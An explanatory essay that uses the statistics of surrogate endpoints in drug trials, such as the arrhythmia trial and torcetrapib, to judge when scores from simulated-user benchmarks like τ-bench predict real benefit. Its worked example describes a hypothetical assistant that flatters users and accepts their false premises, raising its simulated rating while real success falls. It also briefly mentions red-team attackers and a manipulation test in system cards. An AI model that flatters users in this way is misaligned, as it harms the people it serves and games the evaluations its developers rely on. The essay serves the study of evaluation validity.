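# When results from simulated users show that an AI assistant serves real people

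## Surrogate endpoints and simulated users

A simulated user is a language model that plays a person with a task and talks to an AI assistant so that developers can test the assistant. The developers usually want to know whether the assistant would serve a real customer, patient or student with the same need. Medicine has decades of experience with this sort of inference. Many clinical trials measure an outcome that changes quickly, such as blood pressure, in place of one that takes longer to appear, such as stroke. Doctors must then judge what they can infer about the slower outcome from a good result on the quicker one. Trialists call the quicker one a surrogate endpoint. What they have learned about when to trust surrogate endpoints bears directly on how far to trust tests with simulated users.

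### Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials

Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, define a surrogate endpoint as a substitute for a direct measure of how a patient feels, functions or survives. The target outcome is the outcome that the surrogate replaces, which patients and clinicians care about for its own sake. In one of their example trials, investigators measured systolic blood pressure two months after assigning patients to treatment, as a surrogate for stroke, coronary heart disease, heart failure and death from any cause. In another, tumour shrinkage on scans was the surrogate for overall survival.

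Researchers use surrogates largely because they save time and money and because the events that matter are rare. Suppose that two in a hundred patients have a stroke each year and that a new drug prevents a quarter of those strokes. In a one-year trial with 1,000 patients in each group, we would expect 20 strokes without the drug and 15 with it, a difference that chance alone often produces. Blood pressure can be measured in every patient within weeks, so a much smaller and shorter trial can detect an effect on it. Manyara and colleagues report that between 20 and 78 percent of trials use a surrogate as their primary outcome, depending on the disease and how strictly the term is defined. They also note that a small, short trial gives little information about harms and leaves the drug's effect on the target outcome uncertain.

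A surrogate endpoint has to do more than correlate with the target outcome among patients. Grey hair correlates with a higher risk of death because both come with age, but dyeing it does not lower the risk. Trialists who rely on a surrogate expect a drug's effect on the surrogate to predict the drug's effect on the target outcome. That expectation needs its own evidence, from epidemiology, earlier therapies or the biology of the disease.

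Whether a measure counts as a surrogate also depends on which outcome is chosen as the target. *A framework for the definition and interpretation of the use of surrogate endpoints* (Ciani, Manyara and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with two drugs for early Alzheimer's disease, aducanumab and lecanemab. The drugs reduce amyloid plaque, a protein deposit in the brain, and US regulators granted them accelerated approval on that evidence, although findings on cognition were mixed. Plaque is plainly a surrogate, since patients can't feel it. Cognitive impairment is harder to classify. Patients and families notice it directly, but it can also be a surrogate for outcomes years later, such as disability that requires institutional care, or early death. Ciani and colleagues asked people with a stake in trials to classify such intermediate outcomes and found no consensus. Patients and the experts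 who assess health technologies seemed more willing to call them surrogates than clinicians and regulators were.

### A τ-bench task from start to finish

The best-known test with simulated users is *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024). It comes from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, which can act through software tools as well as talk. Its 115 retail tasks take place in an invented online shop with 500 customers, 50 types of product and 1,000 orders. The assistant gets a written shop policy and 15 tools, seven of which can change the shop's database. For each task, the simulated customer, originally a version of GPT-4, gets an instruction that the assistant never sees. The customer sees the conversation but not the tool calls.

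In one of these tasks, the customer is Yusuf Rossi, zip code 19122, who has just received an order. He wants to exchange a mechanical keyboard for a similar one with clicky switches, and a smart thermostat for one that works with Google Home instead of Apple HomeKit. If the shop has no full-size clicky keyboard with RGB backlighting, he will take one with no backlight. According to the instruction, he is also detail-oriented and wants to settle everything in one go.

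Yao and colleagues print the conversation that followed, with GPT-4o as the assistant. The customer gives his order number and mentions "a couple of exchanges". The assistant asks for his email address to verify his identity. He declines to share it and offers his name and zip code, which the assistant uses to find his customer number with a lookup tool. When the assistant asks for details, he describes only the keyboard. The assistant looks up the order, then the 20 versions of the keyboard in the catalogue. The exact match is out of stock, but two full-size clicky models are available, one without a backlight and one with a white backlight. The customer picks the one without a backlight, as instructed, and confirms. The assistant then makes its first call that changes the database, requesting an exchange of the keyboard with a refund of $3.17.

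The customer mentions the thermostat only at this point. The assistant finds a suitable one, gets a second confirmation and calls the exchange tool again. The tool returns an error because the order's status has changed from "delivered" to "exchange requested", and the shop accepts exchanges only on delivered orders. The policy allows one exchange call per order and requires the assistant to collect all the items first and to remind the customer to name them all. The assistant hands the case to a human colleague, and the conversation ends.

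Scoring takes no judgment at all. Each task comes with an annotation of the database changes that a correct assistant would make, in this case a single exchange call that covers both items. A program compares the final database with the one that this call would have produced. It also checks, where the task requires it, that the assistant told the customer certain facts. In another task a customer called Mei Davis wants to know how much money she would save in each of two ways, and the assistant's messages must contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The reward is the product of the two checks:

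$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}} \in \{0, 1\}$$

Rossi's keyboard exchange is in the final database and his thermostat exchange is not, so the task scores zero.

Such a mechanical check works only if each task has exactly one correct outcome. Yao and colleagues therefore rewrote each instruction until they saw no ambiguity in it, and ran every retail task more than 40 times with a GPT-4 Turbo assistant to find suspicious tasks. Even so, they say a reward of 1 may be necessary for success but is not sufficient. For example, an assistant that issued the right refund without asking the customer first would break the policy and still pass.

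Since both parties vary their wording from one run to the next, the same task can succeed on Monday and fail on Tuesday. To capture this, the designers report pass^k, the chance that an assistant succeeds in all of *k* independent attempts at a task. If it succeeds in *c* of *n* trials, the estimate is

$$\text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right]$$

In 2024 GPT-4o, then the best model on the test, solved about 61 percent of the retail tasks in a single attempt but fewer than 25 percent in all eight of eight attempts. Repetition on this scale is affordable because the customer is a program, which cost 23 cents per retail task. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) put people in the same role and allowed them 35 to 40 minutes for four tasks.

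### Where simulated users appear in late 2026

The design has spread beyond the original shop. *J-tau* (2026) adapts it to Japanese. In the telecom tasks of the wider τ-bench family, the simulated customer also has tools, and the assistant must guide the customer through using them. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* adds a bank whose rules are spread across 698 documents, and a telephone version in which the simulated caller may have an accent, call from a noisy café and interrupt. Researchers also use the design to test assistants they have trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour. *Rollout-Time Intervention* (2026) does this on the successor benchmark, τ²-bench.

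*$\tau^\tau$-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tests an AI system that builds a customer-service agent rather than talking to customers itself. The system gets a business's records, a budget and sometimes a simulated client to question. The benchmark then scores the finished agent on conversations with simulated users that the system has never seen. The strongest set-up, Claude Opus 5 working in Claude Code, built agents that passed 23.9 percent of these conversations, while a reference agent written by experts passed 82.2 percent. These scores are two steps removed from real customers, because the system under test only builds the agent, and the agent talks only to simulated users.

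The use of simulated users is most developed in customer service, but other fields now use them too. These include clinical diagnosis and software engineering, according to *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), and Seshadri and colleagues point to work on mathematics tutoring. *CAST* (2026) reports results on τ-trait, which extends τ-bench with a telehealth domain and customers with varied personalities.

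Developers also report tests with simulated people in the documents they publish with new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes automated attackers that take the user's place, probe the model over several turns and change tactics in response to its answers. The model passes only if it withholds unsafe help in every attempt, a rule much like pass^k. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a test of whether the model could run an influence campaign. A variant without safeguards scored in a range that the company associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive, partly because the campaign's targets were simulated.

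### The two substitutions

Most of these tests, apart from the adversarial ones, are meant to provide evidence about alignment. Here, an assistant is aligned with a person when it advances the person's goals, including interests the person would endorse if informed. Rossi's case shows why the definition includes those interests. He willingly confirmed the keyboard exchange, but he would have wanted to know beforehand that it would block the thermostat exchange. An assistant that served him would have told him.

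In a simulated-user test, a model replaces the person and a score replaces the person's benefit. Sometimes one model does both jobs. Zhou and colleagues distinguish simulators that produce the user's side of the conversation from simulators that also rate the assistant. τ-bench scores the assistant by checking a database instead, but this score is also a substitute for the person's benefit, because the database shows "exchange requested" before the parcel arrives and before Rossi has a working thermostat at home.

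A simulated user can be a poor substitute for a person even when the score is accurate. Rossi's outcome depended on when he mentioned the thermostat. The task is easy when the customer names both items in the opening message, but an agent can easily fail it when the customer remembers the second item late. If simulated customers give information at a different point than people do, the database check will correctly record successes and failures that people would not have had. Studies by Zhou and colleagues and by Seshadri and colleagues both found that agents' success rates with people differed from those with simulated users.

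The score can also be wrong even when the simulated customer behaves like a real one. Princeton's *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps 26 of the 50 original airline tasks. The discarded tasks included some with wrong passenger details in the answer key and some whose key required the assistant to cancel flights against policy. Sierra has since corrected many tasks, though *J-tau* reports that some remain unsolvable or have no single right answer. Even with a correct key, the score can fail to show whether the assistant served the customer. The clicky keyboard with the white backlight cost $24.25 less than the one Rossi chose. A real buyer might have changed his mind on seeing the prices, and an assistant that followed his new choice would have scored zero.

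Researchers can isolate the effect of simulating the user by keeping the tasks, the assistant and the database check the same and hiring people to play the customer. Zhou and colleagues did this with 451 participants. Such a study still uses the score as a surrogate for benefit, and its participants carry out an errand from an instruction sheet rather than one of their own.

Three letters, common in the statistics of surrogate endpoints, keep the parts of the argument apart.

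| | In a drug trial | In a simulated-user test |
|---|---|---|
| *Z*, the treatment or assistant | A new blood-pressure drug or a placebo | A new assistant or the current one |
| *S*, the surrogate or simulated score | Systolic blood pressure after two months | Share of simulated conversations that pass the database check |
| *T*, the target outcome | Stroke, heart disease, death | Whether the assistant served the person's goal |

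*S* is a correlate of *T* if the two vary together among patients or conversations, but it is a surrogate only if the effect of *Z* on *S* predicts the effect of *Z* on *T*. A trial compares at least two values of *Z*, but developers often publish *S* for a single assistant. Readers may take a score of 70 percent as a forecast that about 70 percent of real customers would succeed. They may also compare it with a rival's 60 percent and conclude that the higher-scoring assistant would serve more people. The forecast and the ranking need different evidence. If simulated users raise every assistant's score ten points above what it would be with real people, every forecast is wrong but the ranking is still right. If they raise one assistant's score by five points and lower a close rival's by five, the forecasts are accurate on average but the ranking may be reversed.

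## Why a measure that correlates with the outcome can still mislead

In the 1980s doctors often gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress extra heartbeats that start too early, in the heart's lower chambers. Many patients never notice these beats, but survivors who have a lot of them are more likely to die suddenly. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the beats well, so they seemed likely to prevent deaths. *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes* (DeMets, Psaty and Fleming, 2020) reports that hundreds of thousands of patients a year took drugs of this class because of their effect on the heartbeat. A placebo-controlled trial later measured the drugs' effect on survival.

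### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a copy of the registry entry, describes a plan to enrol 4,400 patients at 27 clinical centres, starting in June 1987. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026) reports that patients qualified if they had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six premature beats an hour on a portable recorder. Before randomisation, each patient took a drug openly so that doctors could see whether it worked. Only patients whose premature beats the drug suppressed entered the main trial, in which neither they nor their doctors knew who was getting the drug and who was getting a placebo.

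This preliminary stage favored the surrogate, because the trial enrolled only people whose heartbeat had already responded to the drugs as intended. In April 1989 the investigators stopped encainide and flecainide because too many patients on them were dying. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991) gives the following totals by cause after a mean of ten months.

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
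|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other cardiac causes | 17 | 5 |
| Non-cardiac causes | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

DeMets and colleagues write that the drugs tripled the death rate, though the ratio in the final counts was closer to 2.4. Fainting, heart failure, angina and non-fatal heart attacks were about equally common in the two groups, so a trial that counted those events instead of deaths would have missed the harm. The investigators could not explain the excess deaths.

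The original correlation still held after the trial. For the kind of patient it enrolled, the trial refuted the inference from that correlation that suppressing the beats with these drugs would save lives. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors later applied the result too broadly, to heart diseases on which the trial had no direct data.

### Prentice's conditions

In the month that the two drugs were withdrawn from the trial, a statistics journal published a stricter definition of a surrogate. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed to reserve the word for a variable that can stand in for the target outcome in a statistical test. If we test whether the treatments differ in their effect on the surrogate, that must also be a valid test of whether they differ in their effect on the target. With *Z*, *S* and *T* as before and *f* for a probability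 distribution, the definition is

$$f(S \mid Z) = f(S) \iff f(T \mid Z) = f(T)$$

Under Prentice's definition, a treatment leaves the surrogate unchanged exactly when it leaves the target unchanged. The definition always refers to particular treatments. In Prentice's example, a record of how much people smoke may be a good surrogate for lung cancer when researchers compare anti-smoking education programmes, but it would be useless for comparing drugs that prevent lung cancer without changing how much people smoke.

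To check a candidate surrogate against data, researchers need conditions that they can test. Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, list four:

- The treatment affects the surrogate: $f(S \mid Z) \neq f(S)$.
- The treatment affects the target outcome: $f(T \mid Z) \neq f(T)$.
- The surrogate predicts the target outcome: $f(T \mid S) \neq f(T)$.
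- Once we know the surrogate, the treatment tells us nothing more about the target outcome: $f(T \mid S, Z) = f(T \mid S)$.

The last of these, the independence condition, is the demanding one. It requires that two patients with the same surrogate value have the same prospects even if one took the drug and the other a placebo. To see why Prentice needed it, split the outcome in each treatment group by the value of the surrogate:

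$$f(T \mid Z) = \int f(T \mid S, Z)\, f(S \mid Z)\, dS$$

Under the independence condition, *Z* drops out of the first factor in the integral. The treatment can then change the outcome only by changing how many patients have each surrogate value, so a treatment that doesn't affect the surrogate doesn't affect the outcome either.

The reverse inference, from an effect on the surrogate to an effect on the target, also requires that the surrogate predict the target. Even that is not enough when the surrogate has more than two values. Buyse and Molenberghs construct an example with 500 patients in each group and three surrogate levels, at which 20, 50 and 80 percent of patients have the event, with or without the treatment. The treatment moves patients from the middle level to both extremes, changing the numbers at the three levels from 50, 300 and 150 to 150, 100 and 250. In both groups 280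 patients have the event, so the treatment has no effect on the outcome despite its large effect on the surrogate.

Such cancelling cannot explain the arrhythmia trial's result. A drug had reduced every patient's extra beats, and patients with fewer extra beats die less often. If risk had depended only on the number of extra beats, deaths would have fallen. They rose, so the independence condition must have failed. Among patients with the same number of extra beats, those on the drug must have been in more danger than those on placebo.

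Such failures are usually harder to spot. Buyse and Molenberghs apply the conditions to a trial of interferon-α in 190 patients with age-related macular degeneration, a disease that causes gradual loss of sight. The drug turned out to be harmful. The target outcome was losing at least three lines on an eye chart after a year, and the candidate surrogate was losing at least two lines after six months.

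| | Placebo | Interferon-α |
|---|---|---|
| Lost two lines by six months (*S*) | 38 of 103 | 47 of 87 |
| Lost three lines by one year (*T*) | 39 of 103 | 47 of 87 |
| Lost three lines by one year, among patients who had lost two by six months | 30 of 38 | 38 of 47 |
| Lost three lines by one year, among all other patients | 9 of 65 | 9 of 40 |

The drug clearly affected both the surrogate and the target. The surrogate also predicted the target very well: 80 percent of patients with the early loss had the later one, against 17 percent of the rest. To check the independence condition, we compare the two columns in the last two rows. The interferon patients did slightly worse in both rows, but chance could easily produce differences of this size (P = 0.34), so the data are compatible with the condition. With only 190 patients, though, the data are also compatible with the condition being false.

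The approach has this weakness in general because its independence condition requires that there be no difference, and a statistical test may find none simply because the trial had too few patients. Researchers can therefore use the test to reject a poor surrogate but never to confirm a good one. The first three conditions don't have this problem because they require a difference, which a trial can demonstrate.

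### The proportion of the effect explained

Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992), in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, tried to get round this by asking how much of the treatment's effect the surrogate accounts for. They estimate the effect of the treatment on the target outcome twice, once as it stands (β) and once after adjusting for the surrogate (β<sub>S</sub>), which amounts to comparing patients with the same surrogate value. The proportion explained is

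$$PE = 1 - \frac{\beta_S}{\beta}$$

If adjustment removes the whole effect, the proportion is 1 and the independence condition holds, at least under the statistical model used. If adjustment doesn't change the effect, the proportion is 0.

Freedman and colleagues tried the measure on a trial of cholestyramine, a cholesterol-lowering drug, in 3,806 middle-aged men followed for an average of 7.4 years. Fewer men on the drug had a heart attack or died of coronary disease (6.9 percent against 8.8 percent). In their model, the drug changed the log odds of these events by −0.261, which shrank to −0.131 after adjusting for each man's cholesterol one year into the trial. Cholesterol therefore seemed to explain half of the benefit, but the 95 percent confidence interval for that share ran from 7 percent to 591 percent.

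The interval is wide because the measure divides by β, and even a trial of this size estimated β poorly. The estimate was only about twice its standard error, so the true value could have been close to zero, and a ratio becomes very large when its denominator is close to zero. Freedman and colleagues conclude that a useful estimate requires an effect at least four times its standard error. Even then, a trial would have at most a one-in-four chance of showing that a surrogate explains three quarters of the effect when it actually explains all of it. Buyse and Molenberghs observe that researchers who could measure the effect on the target outcome that precisely would not need a surrogate.

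Larger trials would narrow the interval, but the ratio still would not be a true proportion, because it can fall below 0 or above 1. Suppose a drug raises survival by 4 percentage points. If adjusting for the surrogate turns this gain into a loss of 2 points, the proportion explained is 1.5. If adjusting increases the gain to 6 points, the proportion is −0.5. Such values also occur in real data. A table in Molenberghs (2022), in *The Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, includes 1.34 for a surrogate in ovarian cancer and −0.94 for one in schizophrenia. The estimate for colorectal cancer, 0.51, looks plausible, but its interval runs from −4.97 to 5.99.

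Buyse and Molenberghs trace the problem to two different quantities inside the ratio. When surrogate and target are both normally distributed and on a standardised scale,

$$PE = \rho \times \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

where ρ is the correlation between surrogate and target among patients on the same treatment, and α and β are the treatment's effects on surrogate and target. The correlation describes patients and the fraction describes the treatment. Multiplying them together hides which of the two is responsible for a good or a bad value. In the eye trial, the data pinned down the first quantity far better than the second. Patients with the early loss of vision had about 18 times the odds of the later loss, after adjustment for treatment, and even the low end of the confidence interval was nearly 9. The proportion explained was 0.45, with an interval from −0.30 to 4.35. Buyse and Molenberghs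 therefore prefer to report the two quantities separately. The second becomes much more informative when researchers can estimate it across many trials.

A low proportion does not always mean the surrogate is poor, either. Freedman and colleagues point out that cholesterol varies a lot within the same man, so a single reading is a noisy measure of the level that affects his arteries. Adjusting for that reading removes only part of the treatment's effect, even if the treatment works entirely through cholesterol. Scores from simulated users are noisy in the same way when each task is run only once.

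### Causal routes to failure

Statistical tests can reveal that a surrogate has failed, but not why. The best-known explanation is in a 1996 paper by Fleming and DeMets, who summed it up as "a correlate does not a surrogate make". DeMets and colleagues repeat the argument in their 2020 guide. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (2022) draws the ideal case as a chain in which the treatment changes the surrogate and the surrogate changes survival, with no other path from treatment to survival. A surrogate can mislead because a link in this chain is missing or the treatment also affects the outcome by another path.

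A surrogate measure can mislead when it is not part of how the disease causes harm. The disease may cause both the abnormal measurement and the bad outcome, as age causes both grey hair and death. A drug that corrects only the measurement will then not improve the outcome.

In other cases the surrogate does lie on a path to the outcome, but the disease has other paths as well. A drug that blocks only the surrogate's path will help less than the surrogate suggests, and a drug that acts on the others may help more. Molenberghs gives an example of a drug that helped more, from chronic granulomatous disease, an inherited disorder in which white blood cells fail to kill certain bacteria. Interferon-γ had no effect on bacterial killing in the laboratory or on the cells' production of superoxide, a chemical they use to kill bacteria. Yet patients who took it had only about a third as many serious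 infections, so researchers who relied on the surrogates would have rejected a drug that worked.

The treatment may also have effects unrelated to the disease. The standard example is torcetrapib, a drug that blocks CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol between the particles that carry it in the blood. Torcetrapib raised HDL cholesterol, which is associated with a lower risk of heart disease, and lowered LDL cholesterol, which is associated with a higher risk. Both surrogates suggested that the drug would help. But in the ILLUMINATE trial, reported in 2007, patients at high risk of heart disease who took torcetrapib had a 25 percent higher rate of cardiovascular events and a 58 percent higher death rate than those who did not.

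Torcetrapib also raised blood pressure, and the investigators expected this to account for some of the deaths. But according to the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010), patients whose systolic pressure rose more were less likely to die than those whose pressure rose less. This doesn't rule out blood pressure as a cause, because nobody had assigned patients at random to a large or a small rise, and those with a large rise may have been healthier to begin with. The investigators also suspected aldosterone, a hormone that regulates salt and that rose in patients on the drug. Deaths were more common among treated patients with larger changes in potassium or bicarbonate, which supports this suspicion, but these changes were not assigned at random either. The American College of Cardiology adds that blocking CETP may itself do harm, and that the cause is not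 known for certain.

A later drug of the same class suggests that side effects may not have been torcetrapib's only problem. Lincoff, Nicholls and colleagues report in *Evacetrapib and Cardiovascular Outcomes in High-Risk Vascular Disease* that evacetrapib also improved patients' cholesterol. After a median of 26 months, 12.9 percent of patients on the drug and 12.8 percent on placebo had had a cardiovascular event. Evacetrapib did not cause the harm seen with torcetrapib, but it did not reduce cardiovascular events either. At least part of the improvement in cholesterol that these drugs produced probably did not help prevent heart attacks.

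Cholesterol looked promising as a surrogate in the cholestyramine trial. Freedman and colleagues recommended using it to test later drugs, provided those drugs worked by a mechanism similar to cholestyramine's. DeMets and colleagues are more cautious, and warn that a surrogate validated for one drug may fail for another in the same class.

### The surrogate paradox

Evacetrapib improved its surrogate but did not produce the benefit that the improvement predicted. Torcetrapib and the arrhythmia drugs also improved their surrogates, but patients did worse. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (2023) defines this as the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse.

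*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* (MacCormick, Czanner and Faragher, 2015) sets out three questions that the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele devised for judging whether a measure that correlates with the outcome might still mislead.

A treatment might harm the target outcome other than through the surrogate, which is the usual explanation for torcetrapib's failure. The treatment does net harm if this effect is larger than the benefit that comes through the surrogate.

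A surrogate and an outcome may be correlated only because they have a common cause. Suppose a certain blood protein is slightly harmful, but patients with a mild form of a disease make more of it than patients with a severe form. Of 100 mild patients, 80 have a high level, and of 100 severe patients, 20 do. Among mild patients, 5 percent of those with a low level die, compared with 8 percent of those with a high level. Among severe patients, the figures are 30 and 33 percent. A doctor who doesn't know which patients are mild will find that 13 percent of those with a high level die, compared with 25 percent of those with a low level, and will conclude that the protein protects people. But a drug that gives everyone a high level would raise the overall death rate from 19 to 20.5 percent.

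A surrogate can mislead when the treatment changes it in different people from those for whom it matters. Suppose that 70 percent of an AI assistant's users are experienced and would complete their task with almost any assistant, while the other 30 percent are beginners who depend on its help. In simulated conversations, a new version's rating rises by 2 points with experienced users and falls by 2 points with beginners, so the average rises by 0.8 points. With real people, the success rate stays the same among experienced users and falls by 20 percentage points among beginners, for an overall loss of 6 percentage points.

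If the answer to all three questions is "probably not", the paradox is unlikely. A "yes" is only a warning, because a direct harm may be too small to outweigh the benefit. MacCormick and colleagues note that the answers depend on background knowledge and judgment.

Prentice's conditions don't settle them either, according to MacCormick and colleagues. One reason is that a trial can't confirm the independence condition, and another is that people usually compare averages. Suppose that 20 percent of users succeed after a one-star conversation, 60 percent after a three-star one and 70 percent after a five-star one, no matter which assistant they used. The independence condition then holds exactly. The current assistant always gets three stars. The new one gets five stars in 60 percent of conversations and one star in the rest, so its average is higher, at 3.4. Yet only 50 percent of its users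 succeed, compared with 60 percent with the current one. This drop is predictable from the full distribution of ratings but not from the average.

### A worked example with an assistant

Suppose a company has tested its current assistant on the same tasks with both simulated and real users. Simulated users rate each conversation from 0 to 10, and the company records whether real users achieve what they came for. Across tasks, each extra point in the simulated rating is associated with a real success rate 5 percentage points higher. The current assistant has an average rating of 6, and 60 percent of real users succeed.

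The company then builds a new assistant that gets an average rating of 8. The company multiplies the 2-point gain by 5 and forecasts that real success will rise by 10 percentage points, to 70 percent.

The new assistant is more agreeable than the old one, and it accepts what users tell it. A customer may write that she has 90 days to return a jacket when the shop allows 30. The old assistant would have corrected her, but the new one says it is happy to help whenever she is ready, and she misses the deadline. The simulated customers seldom make such mistakes, because the company wrote their instructions to agree with the shop's records. They respond well to the friendlier tone and are rarely affected by the assistant's failure to correct mistakes. With real people, accepting what users say lowers success by 15 percentage points at every level of the simulated rating.

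The probability of real success is then

$$P(T = 1 \mid S, Z) = 0.30 + 0.05\,S - 0.15\,Z$$

where *S* is the simulated rating and *Z* is 0 for the current assistant and 1 for the new one. The current assistant gives 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.60. The new one gives 0.30 + 0.40 − 0.15 = 0.55. The company expected a gain of 10 points and gets a loss of 5.

| Prentice's condition | In the example | Does it hold? |
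|---|---|---|
| The assistant affects the simulated rating | The average rises from 6 to 8 | Yes |
| The assistant affects real success | Success falls from 60 to 55 percent | Yes |
| The rating predicts real success | With either assistant, 5 percentage points per rating point | Yes |
| At a given rating, success does not depend on the assistant | At a rating of 8, 70 percent succeed with the current assistant and 55 percent with the new one | No |

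The independence condition fails because the new assistant has an effect of −15 points at a fixed rating, which the company left out of its forecast. The proportion explained also shows this failure, but it is harder to interpret. The unadjusted effect is −5 points, so the proportion is 1 − 15/5 = −2, which literally means that the rating explains minus 200 percent of the change.

The company would have made the same forecast with a hundred times as many conversations with the current assistant. Its estimate of 5 points of success per rating point was already correct. Even if the ratings had predicted every real outcome perfectly, data from the current assistant could not have revealed a shift that occurs only with the new one. To find the shift, the company also needs real outcomes from the new assistant.

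Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, distinguish two ways of using surrogates. The first combines the treatment's effect on the surrogate with the surrogate's effect on the outcome, and the company did something similar when it multiplied 2 by 5. That calculation follows the logic of a causal chain, which is already doubtful here because a simulated customer's rating does not cause anything to happen to a real customer. The second is to check how well past treatments' effects on the surrogate predicted their effects on the outcome, which requires a collection of trials, or of assistants, with both measurements.

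In the example, whether the new assistant helps or harms depends on the size of the shift. With a gain of 2 rating points, it is still an improvement if accepting false premises lowers success by less than 10 percentage points at every rating. At exactly 10 it makes no difference, and above 10 it does harm. The shift can also go the other way. Suppose a third assistant corrects customers' mistakes more often than the current one. Simulated customers find this slightly tiresome and rate it one point lower, while real success rises by 15 percentage points at every rating. The company would forecast a 5-point fall in success and reject an assistant that would have raised it by 10 points.

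## Testing a surrogate across many trials

A single trial gives one estimate of a drug's effect on the surrogate and one of its effect on the target outcome, so it can't show whether drugs that improve the surrogate more also help patients more. In 2000 Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues proposed collecting many trials that had measured both outcomes and treating each trial as one data point. Their approach drops Prentice's requirement that the surrogate capture the drug's whole effect. A drug may also help or harm patients in ways the surrogate doesn't capture, as long as its effect on the surrogate still predicts its effect on the target.

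### One data point per trial

The method has two stages. According to Weir and Taylor, its inventors first tried to fit everything in a single model, but the computation was too heavy. In the first stage, statisticians estimate both effects separately in each trial. For patient *j* in trial *i*, with *Z* equal to 1 for the drug and 0 for the control treatment,

$$S_{ij} = \mu_{Si} + \alpha_i Z_{ij} + \varepsilon_{Sij} \qquad\qquad T_{ij} = \mu_{Ti} + \beta_i Z_{ij} + \varepsilon_{Tij}$$

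The μ terms are the averages in the trial's control group, and α and β are the drug's effects on the surrogate and the target, respectively. The ε terms are each patient's distance from the average of their own group. If patients who do better than their group on the surrogate also tend to do better on the target, the two ε terms correlate. The square of that correlation is the individual-level R².

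In the second stage, the statisticians regress the effects on the target on the effects on the surrogate, with one point for each trial:

$$\beta_i = \gamma_0 + \gamma_1 \alpha_i + \text{error}_i$$

The trial-level R² is the share of the variation in β that this line accounts for. It is 1 if the line predicts every trial's effect on the target exactly, and 0 if the effect on the surrogate doesn't help predict it.

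Suppose that six trials have compared blood-pressure drugs with placebo, with these results:

| Trial | Extra fall in systolic pressure on the drug (mmHg) | Strokes prevented per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −2.0 |
| B | 2 | 1.6 |
| C | 4 | 2.2 |
| D | 6 | 3.8 |
| E | 8 | 6.4 |
| F | 10 | 6.0 |

In trial A the drug left blood pressure unchanged and patients on it had two more strokes per thousand. The best-fitting line is

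$$T\text{ effect} = -1 + 0.8 \times S\text{ effect}$$

The six stroke results have a mean of 3. Their squared distances from that mean add up to 48.8, and their squared distances from the line add up to 4.0. The trial-level R² is therefore 1 − 4.0/48.8, or 0.92.

These numbers don't measure whether, within a trial, the patients with lower pressure had fewer strokes. That association can be strong even when the trial-level one is close to zero. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* gives an example from operable breast cancer, where some patients take drugs before surgery. If the surgeon then finds no tumour left, doctors call it a pathological complete response. In 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those with a complete response had a 56 percent lower rate of later events such as relapse or death. But the trial-level R² was only 0.03 (95 percent confidence interval 0 to 0.25), so drugs that produced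 more complete responses did not predictably keep more patients free of these events.

One possible reason is that doctors act on the surrogate. A patient whose tumour has not disappeared may get more aggressive treatment after surgery. If that treatment works, the group with fewer complete responses can end up doing as well as the other group, and the trial-level association can vanish even if the surrogate lies on the causal path. Critics of the analysis also pointed out that the 12 trials compared very different treatments in patients with different types of tumour. Some argued that the strong association among patients was enough to make complete response a surrogate. However weak the meta-analysis is, that association can't show whether a treatment's effect on complete response predicts its effect on the final outcome.

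Disease-free survival, the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies, was a much better surrogate after surgery for HER2-positive breast cancer. Among patients, its correlation with overall survival was 0.90. Across eight trials with 21,480 patients, the trial-level R² was 0.85 (0.67 to 1.00), although the analysts had excluded one outlying trial.

### How high R² has to be

Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care (IQWiG), which assesses the benefits of treatments, regards a surrogate as highly reliable if the correlation between treatment effects on the surrogate and on the final outcome has a 95 percent confidence interval that starts at 0.85 or higher, equivalent to an R² of 0.72. No other such agency sets a numerical minimum, according to *Methods for Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints for Health Technology Assessment Decision Making* (Bujkiewicz, Ciani and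 colleagues, 2026). Cancer researchers often use a looser convention, which *Progression-free survival 2 (PFS2) as a surrogate endpoint for overall survival (OS)* (Filis, Filis and colleagues, 2026) gives as an R² of at least 0.7. Disease-free survival in HER2-positive breast cancer meets that convention with an estimated R² of 0.85, but its confidence interval starts at 0.67, below the 0.72 needed for IQWiG's top grade.

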